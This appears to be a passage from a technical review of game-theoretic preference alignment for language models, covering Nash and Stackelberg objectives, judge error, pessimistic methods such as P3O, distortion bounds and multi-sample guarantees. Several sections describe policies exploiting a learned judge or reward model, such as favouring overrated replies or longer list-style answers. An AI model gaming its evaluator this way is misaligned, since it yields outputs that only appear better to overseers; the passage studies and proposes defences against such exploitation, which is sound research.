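In general, this bound can't be improved. If people prefer A to B 55% of the time and the judge predicts a tie, then always giving B is a Nash policy under the judge's preferences, but people prefer B to A only 45% of the time. By the same argument, the lower bound for the KL-penalised equilibrium falls by ε.

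The summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues suggests how large ε can be. The training judge and PaLM 2 Large differed by 25 points on how often self-play beat the RLHF baseline, so at least one of them must differ from people's preferences by more than 12 points. With ε = 0.12, the guaranteed win rate would be 38%.

Developers usually measure a judge's *average* error on pairs like those in its training data, which gives a far weaker guarantee. Suppose μ gives a reply D once in 1,000 responses. People always prefer any other reply to D and are indifferent among the rest. A judge predicts every preference correctly except that it always prefers D. About 0.2% of pairs from μ contain D and another reply, so the judge's average error is about 0.002. Yet the judge's Nash policy always gives D, which always loses to any other reply.

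More generally, suppose neither a policy nor its opponent gives any response more than K times as often as μ does. The judge's error on their win rate is then at most K² times its average error on pairs from μ. Optimisation raises K, and does so for the responses that the judge overrates most.

A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. In this example, the judge's score for D is 0.5 higher than for every other reply against any opponent, so IPO's objective and the penalised game have the same solution. The policy gives D 13% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 96% of the time at τ = 0.05. The penalty also limits good but unusual responses as strictly as responses that the judge has misjudged. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore proposes training the reward model to give cautious scores instead. In its experiments, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty exploited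 an ordinary reward model but produced a good policy with the cautious one, even though that policy was far from π_ref.

### Limiting the opponent and doubting the judge

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same caution to preference games. It starts with the set of all preference functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. A pessimistic Nash policy maximises its lowest win rate against any opponent under any preference function in this set.

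This kind of caution can lead a policy to favour responses that are missing from the data. In the earlier example, A always beats B and the data never include C. The pessimistic Nash policy gives A half the time and C half the time, because the imagined opponent can always give C, and the set includes a preference function under which C wins every time. If C is in fact terrible, a policy that always gives A beats the pessimistic one 75% of the time. (The formula that Gupta and colleagues print would give 100%, but half of those comparisons are between A and itself.) A cautious reward model avoids this problem by giving unseen responses low scores, which steer the policy away from them.

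Their remedy is to let the opponent use only responses that the data cover. The *restricted Nash objective* is

choose π to maximise the minimum of p(π ≻ π') over covered opponents π' and plausible preference functions p.

In the example, the opponent can then give only A or B, and the solution always gives A.

The guarantee assumes that there is no KL penalty, that the true preference function is in the plausible set, and that any two functions in the set differ by at most ε on average over pairs from μ. A policy is covered if it gives no response more than K times as often as μ does. Under the true preferences, some covered policy beats or ties every covered opponent. Switching to another plausible function changes its win rate against any of them by at most K²ε, so its lowest win rate across covered opponents and plausible functions is at least ½ − K²ε. The restricted Nash policy maximises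 this lowest win rate, and the true function is one of the plausible ones, so the policy's true win rate against any covered opponent is also at least ½ − K²ε.

Gupta and colleagues prove a looser bound for a broader definition of coverage. With K = 2 and ε = 0.01, their bound guarantees a win rate of 10%, while the argument above guarantees 46%. Neither bound applies to opponents that give responses outside the data. In the two-population example, a policy that always gives A satisfies the restricted objective, but C may beat A every time.

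The exact objective is too hard to optimise for a language model, so their algorithm, P3O, approximates it. It trains two networks against each other:

1. The policy takes gradient steps to win more often against a moving average of its earlier versions, optionally mixed with μ.
2. A *preference player*, which starts as a copy of the learned judge, takes gradient steps to lower the policy's win rate. A penalty keeps its predictions close to the original judge's on pairs like those in the data.

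If the policy wins by writing unusual responses, the preference player can rank those responses lower and still fit the data almost as well, because few of the preference pairs contain them. It can't easily do this with responses that are common in the data.

Gupta and colleagues tested P3O on summarisation and helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the evaluator. P3O beat DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE, on both tasks. It also beat Nash-EMA, which has no protection against judge error, on summarisation but not on dialogue. In dialogue, Nash-EMA's replies were 40–50% longer than P3O's, and more than half were lists. When they asked the evaluator for answers that were both helpful and concise, P3O won clearly. This supports their explanation that Nash-EMA exploits a preference for longer answers, but it also shows that the ranking depends on the evaluator's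 instructions.

On summarisation, P3O moved further from π_ref than REINFORCE did, but REINFORCE's summaries grew much longer and P3O's did not. This is good evidence that distance from π_ref is a poor measure of how far a policy has exploited its judge. Gupta and colleagues left μ out of the opponent mixture in both language tasks because π_ref and μ were similar, so these tasks mainly test the preference player and provide less evidence about restricting the opponent. The researchers tested the restriction itself on problems with three responses. It helped most when the rarely sampled response was bad, but ordinary Nash training could do better when that response was good.

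### Searching for the judge's mistakes

P3O makes training more cautious but does not improve the judge. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026), Formenti, Agrawal and Garg instead look for comparisons that people could label to improve the judge. Since they can't observe the judge's errors during training, they train five judges on separate parts of a dataset and measure how much the five predictions vary.

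Two language models then play a *Stackelberg game*, in which the Leader writes a response and the Follower reads it before writing another. The Follower aims for a pair on which the judges disagree as much as possible, and the Leader tries to write responses for which no such alternative exists. Formenti and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty on each player, the game has a single equilibrium and their algorithm's latest policies converge to it in the tabular case. The cycling seen in self-play does not arise, because the Follower's best reply to a given response does not depend on how often the Leader writes that response.

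The true preferences came from a large language model rather than people. Disagreement among the judges was a useful but imperfect sign of error. Their average prediction was correct for 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

The researchers then flagged comparisons whose disagreement exceeded a threshold. This flagged 10% of the untrained models' comparisons and 33.7% of the trained models'. Comparisons that were both flagged and misjudged rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all comparisons, but the judges' overall error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%.

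For a developer who pays for labels, the share of flagged comparisons that contain an error matters more. That share was 29.7% for the trained models and about 44% for the untrained ones (4.4% out of roughly 10%). The gap narrows to about 22% for the trained models and 26% for the untrained ones if only errors on clear preferences count (those more than 30 points from a tie). A developer could therefore generate about twice as many comparisons with the untrained models, flag them the same way, and find as many errors with fewer labels. The game reduces the number of comparisons a developer has to generate, but generating them usually costs less than labelling them.

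Formenti and colleagues used small models and did not retrain the judges on the errors they found, so it is still unknown whether the search makes a judge more reliable. The method also misses any error that all five judges share, and a gap common to all their training data could cause such an error. In an encouraging side result, the Leader, trained only to avoid disagreement, won 54.9% of its comparisons with a policy trained by Nash learning from human feedback.

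### Offline labels or a learned judge?

Offline IPO has no judge to exploit. In the example with reply D, people's labels would show that D loses, and IPO would lower its probability. But with few labels, D might never appear in the data. IPO would then have to extrapolate too, and because this happens inside the policy, the developer can't test the result separately.

Online equilibrium methods use a judge to compare newly generated responses, but their convergence proofs usually assume the judge is correct. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) and the INPO paper by Zhang and colleagues both assume that training can query the preference function itself. If a developer replaces that function with a judge fitted to the offline labels, its comparisons add no information about people's preferences. The impossibility theorem of Huang and colleagues applies to any method that starts from the offline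 labels, including fitting a judge to them and then training online against it.

The judge may still extrapolate better than the policy would, which could explain part of the advantage of online training in the experiments. A judge trained on other data, or people labelling fresh responses, can add information that the original file lacks. In the two-population example, a million more labels comparing A with B would not help distinguish the populations, but five labels comparing C with A would nearly settle which population they came from. C would win all five comparisons in population 1, but in population 2 it would win all five only about once in 1,000 attempts.

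## Is never losing to another policy the right aim?

Never losing is a reasonable aim when a developer can learn only from comparisons and doesn't know which rivals the policy will meet. It also leads to a surprisingly good guarantee on average user satisfaction. But it can let a bare majority decide what everyone gets. It also assumes that each policy writes one reply without seeing the other's, which is often not how people use these systems.

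### The case for a worst-case standard

A preference label records which reply someone chose, but not how much better they thought it was. Turning labels into utilities requires a further assumption, such as Bradley–Terry. Win rates don't require that assumption, so Cai and colleagues treat an aligned policy as one that no other policy dominates, rather than one that maximises an unobserved utility. Such a policy is also stable, because if every alternative wins against it at most half the time, the judges' preferences give a developer no reason to switch.

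The standard also suits a developer who knows little about the rivals. A developer who knew how likely each rival was could get the highest expected win rate by training against a random draw from them, which is the fixed-opponent objective with the mixture of rivals as μ. Without those probabilities, preparing for the worst case makes more sense, but it can greatly reduce the win rate if the worst-case rival never appears. In the extreme example from earlier, guarding against a reply that μ gave once in 100 times lowered the Nash policy's win rate against μ by 47 percentage points.

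How convincing this is depends on what a preference probability means. Formenti and colleagues argue that it should express how likely a single decision maker is to prefer one reply, not the share of people who prefer it. On their reading, a value of 51% reflects doubt about which reply is better. If it is instead a share of people, choosing the majority's reply gives the other 49% one they like less, and we have to ask how much worse it is for them.

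### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 10% of the people who ask a question need a technical answer, and the other 90% slightly prefer a plain one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the technical answer is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second. The plain answer is worth 0 to the first group and 0.05 to the second. The technical answer therefore has an average utility of 0.10, more than twice the plain answer's 0.045.

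If everyone always picked the answer they liked better, the plain one would win 90% of comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people choose with some randomness. Each person has their own utilities u, between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β · (u(y) − u(y'))). A larger β makes choices less random. At β = log 99, or about 4.6, the technical group picks its answer 99% of the time, while the others pick the plain answer only 56% of the time. The plain answer then wins just 50.2% of comparisons, but the unpenalised Nash policy still always gives it, as do the unpenalised versions of IPO and DPO.

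*Distortion* measures how bad this kind of loss can get. It is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy a method produces, for the worst-case population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest average utility possible.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

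D = (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½)

when there are many possible replies. For large β, D is about β/2. The proof uses a population like the one above, but balanced so that every pair of replies ties. The labels are then coin tosses and contain no information about which reply the minority values so highly. With several comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any method that rarely gives a reply that loses to all the others, which includes RLHF and Nash learning.

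| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

At β = log 99, D is 2.34, so the Nash policy always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The guarantee for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit is 18%. IPO without a penalty has the same guarantee, because all three methods then choose the reply with the highest average score against μ.

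The proof for Nash learning is short. Write U(π) for the average utility of a policy. Because the logistic function is steepest at zero and flattens out, any two policies satisfy

P(π ≻ π') − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(π').

Let π be the Nash policy and π' the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including π', so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives U(π') ≤ D · U(π). The guarantee about win rates therefore implies a separate guarantee about utility. With a KL penalty instead of a KL limit, the same bound holds against every policy that is no further from π_ref than the Nash policy is.

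RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit because it learns from comparisons with replies that the policy can't give. The construction that Gölz and colleagues use has three replies, and with β = log 99 it can look like this:

| Reply | Utility to 96% of people | Utility to 4% of people | Average utility | Win rate against reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
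| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 50% |

Suppose μ gives reply 3 99% of the time and otherwise gives replies 1 and 2 equally often, while π_ref gives only replies 1 and 2. Nearly all the comparisons involve reply 3, and reply 2 does slightly better against it than reply 1 does, so RLHF ranks reply 2 above reply 1. Yet reply 1 beats reply 2 in 70% of direct comparisons and has five times its average utility. The Nash policy chooses reply 1, because neither it nor its opponents can give reply 3.

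This failure requires μ to differ greatly from π_ref. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two are the same, as in the basic DPO recipe. If the two replies in a pair aren't independent draws, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. The researchers point out that this matters for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between models and deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often.

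These are worst-case results, and optimising against a fixed opponent can give higher average utility in a particular population. Suppose 60% of people value replies X, Y and Z at 0.5, 1 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 1, 0 and 0. At β = log 99, Y beats X 55% of the time and Z 79% of the time, so the Nash policy always gives Y, for an average utility of 0.6. With uniform μ, X has a higher average score than Y, 0.63 against 0.61, because X beats Z 94% of the time. IPO without a penalty therefore chooses X, which everyone values at 0.5 or more, for an average utility of 0.7.

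The bounds also treat one person's utility of 1 as equal to another's, which comparison data can't confirm. But switching to RLHF or DPO doesn't remove the problem and gives a worse guarantee, which weakens the welfare objection. To do better, a developer needs information about how much people care, such as ratings or several linked choices from each person.

### What happens to minority tastes

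A policy can have high average utility and still leave a group with none. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which properties a preference game can guarantee, assuming that no two replies tie exactly.

The *Smith set* is the smallest group of replies in which every member beats every reply outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that reply. In rock, paper, scissors it contains all three. A method is *Smith consistent* if its policy produces only replies from this set. The unpenalised Nash policy meets this condition. IPO can fail it, as it did when it ranked A above the Condorcet winner B.

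To find out how much the exact payoff matters, Shi and colleagues replace the win probability in the game with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). For any Ψ that is continuous at ½, they prove that the game is Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t.

Plain win rates and log-odds both satisfy the two conditions. A learned judge can therefore overstate or understate the size of every majority without pushing the policy outside the Smith set, as long as it correctly identifies which reply the majority prefers in each pair and its two probabilities for the pair add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't ensure that these probabilities add up to one. A judge that favours whichever reply comes first, for example, can break Smith consistency.

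Smith consistency doesn't protect minorities, because majorities determine which replies are in the Smith set. Without a penalty or ties, the Nash policy is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a reply that beats every other. If there is one, the policy always gives that reply, even if it wins by only 51% to 49%. Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy under that model is always a single reply.

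*Preference matching* asks for more variety. Under Bradley–Terry, the matching policy gives each reply with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If 51% of people prefer one of two replies, the policy gives it 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no game can guarantee this if three conditions hold:

- A reply's payoff against itself is a fixed constant.
- Its payoff against another reply is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities.
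- Neither rule depends on the number of possible replies.

One payoff works if it can depend on the number of replies, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

The theorem covers games without a KL penalty, and adding one can avoid its conclusion. If the payoff is log-odds and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the solution of the penalised game is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). This is the matching policy when π_ref is uniform and τ = 1. A penalty towards a uniform distribution amounts to a reward for spreading probability over many replies, so a developer could add it without having a uniform model. With the usual π_ref and plain win rates, though, the penalised Nash policy doesn't generally match preferences. It also gives some probability to every reply that π_ref can produce, including those outside the Smith set.

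A developer may not want a matching policy. Suppose 80% of people always want one reply and 20% always want the other. The matching policy gives a random person their favourite 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always gave the majority's choice. But the minority gets its favourite 20% of the time instead of never. Bad replies cause a more serious problem. If one good reply beats each of 1,000 bad ones 99% of the time, the matching policy gives the good reply only 99/1,099, or about 9%, of the time. Matching therefore makes sense only among replies that are already good enough, and a developer needs some other rule to select those.

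### When the rival answers second

The Nash guarantee assumes that a rival may know our policy but must choose its reply without seeing ours. An editor who improves a draft can see it first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which the Follower reads the Leader's reply y before writing y'. The Leader maximises P(y ≻ y') and the Follower minimises it, with a separate KL penalty on each. The game has a unique solution when both penalties have positive weight and the reference policies give every reply a nonzero probability.

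Without penalties, the Follower gives whichever reply most often beats the one it has seen. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, so it can always give the reply whose lowest win rate against any single alternative is highest. If there is a Condorcet winner, which beats every other reply, its worst result is a tie with itself, so the Leader and the Nash policy both give that reply.

The two standards differ when preferences are cyclic. In the earlier game, for example, paper beats rock 90% of the time and the other two contests are 60–40, so the Nash policy favours scissors but sometimes gives rock or paper.

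| Policy | Worst case if the rival cannot see the reply | Worst case if the rival can see the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nash mixture | 50% | 35% |
| Always scissors (a Leader's best choice) | 40% | 40% |

The mixture's advantage depends on the rival choosing its reply without seeing the mixture's. When the mixture plays rock, a rival that sees it can answer with paper and win 90% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues see the randomness of Nash policies as a drawback when users need consistent answers, whereas Shi and colleagues value it for preserving diversity. Both views are reasonable, since someone who asks the same medical question twice probably wants the same advice, but someone who asks twice for a story idea may not want the same idea again.

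The Follower is also useful because its successive replies can cover the favourites of different groups. Suppose three equally large groups rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the Leader gives A, the Follower answers with C, which two thirds of people prefer to A. Given C, it writes B, and given B, it writes A. The first three replies therefore include every group's favourite. Three independent draws from the Nash policy, which gives each reply a third of the time, would include all three only 22% of the time.

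Pásztor and colleagues report that, in tests on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently beat RLHF and Nash baselines. The Follower starts from a finished reply and so uses more computation per answer, which gives it an advantage over a policy that writes only once. The Leader is the better comparison for single replies, and it did only about as well as the approximate Nash policy. The Follower also improved replies from models it hadn't trained with, so it is a rival in practice too.

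### When users see several replies

Many systems let a user ask for another answer or choose from a list. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a policy that writes k replies, from which the user picks a favourite, against a rival policy that writes only one. If the rival's reply is identical to the favourite, the first policy is counted as the winner.

Drawing several samples from a Nash policy may not help at all. Suppose 51% of people always prefer reply B and 49% always prefer reply A. The Nash policy always gives B, so even with ten samples it loses 49% of the time to a rival that gives A. A policy that gives each reply half the time does far better with several samples. With two, the rival's best choice is B, which wins only if the user prefers B and both samples are A. This happens 0.51 × 0.25 ≈ 13% of the time, so the policy wins or ties the other 87%. If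 each side gave only one reply and ties counted as half, the same policy would lose to one that always gives B by just 50.5% to 49.5%.

Cai and Zheng prove that for every k there is a policy whose k independent samples win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any policy that gives one reply, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 67% for two replies and 80% for four. The theorem applies even if people disagree with one another, as long as each person ranks the replies consistently or chooses among them by an extension of Bradley–Terry to sets.

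Their proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each write one reply, and a player's payoff is the probability that its reply beats all k of the others. At an equilibrium where everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, because all the players have the same chance. No player can gain by switching, so no rival can beat k samples from that policy more often than this. For k = 1, the result is the ordinary Nash policy. The payoff has to require beating all the others at once. If it were the average win rate against them, as in multiplayer Nash preference optimisation, the ordinary Nash policy would be an equilibrium and extra samples might not help.

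If the rival also draws ℓ independent replies from a fixed policy, the best possible guarantee is k/(k + ℓ), so four replies against four guarantee only 50%.

A policy trained to write a long list of replies can be weak when users see only one. Cai and Zheng prove that if a policy has the optimal guarantee for k samples, its guarantee with ℓ samples is at least min(k, ℓ)/(k + 1). For a policy trained for four replies, this lower bound is 20% when it writes one, compared with 50% for a Nash policy. Training is also harder. For k above one, they prove that gradient training can stop only at a suitable equilibrium, but they don't prove that it reaches one.

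### When the cheaper objective is enough

Equilibrium methods take more work because they keep generating and judging new replies, and the extra work brings little benefit if both objectives favour the same replies. The A/B/C example showed that the objectives can favour different replies even when preferences have no cycles. To rule this out, preferences must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, or at least come close enough that the top reply doesn't depend on the opponent.

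Testing directly for strong stochastic transitivity takes many labels. A developer needs about 200 independent judgements of the same pair to detect a 60–40 majority with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 800 to detect a 55–45 majority. Three replies to one prompt make three pairs, so even a small test takes hundreds of judgements per prompt.

A test that uses average scores needs fewer labels, because all of a reply's comparisons count towards one average. The developer takes several good replies to each prompt and has people compare them with samples from μ, then with samples from the strongest policy available. If the same reply has the highest average both times on nearly all prompts, changing the opponent would make little difference to what training favours. If the order often changes, the choice of opponent matters for that task.

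Training both an equilibrium policy and a fixed-opponent policy would give stronger evidence. Both should use equally fresh samples, the same judge and separately tuned penalties. Otherwise, gains from new data could be mistaken for gains from the equilibrium objective. Repeated IPO did far better than one-pass IPO in the Llama-3 experiment, so a developer might get much of the improvement without an equilibrium method. The developer should compare the two policies directly and train a new opponent against each. If the fixed-opponent policy does about as well in both tests, its method is good enough for that task and takes less computation.

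Whether never losing to another policy is the right aim probably depends on the task. For arithmetic questions with one correct answer, nearly everyone prefers a correct reply to a wrong one, and it hardly matters which policy wrote the wrong one. Advice on a disputed personal question is a harder case, because groups may want different things and the ranking of the best replies may depend on which other replies the judges compare them with.
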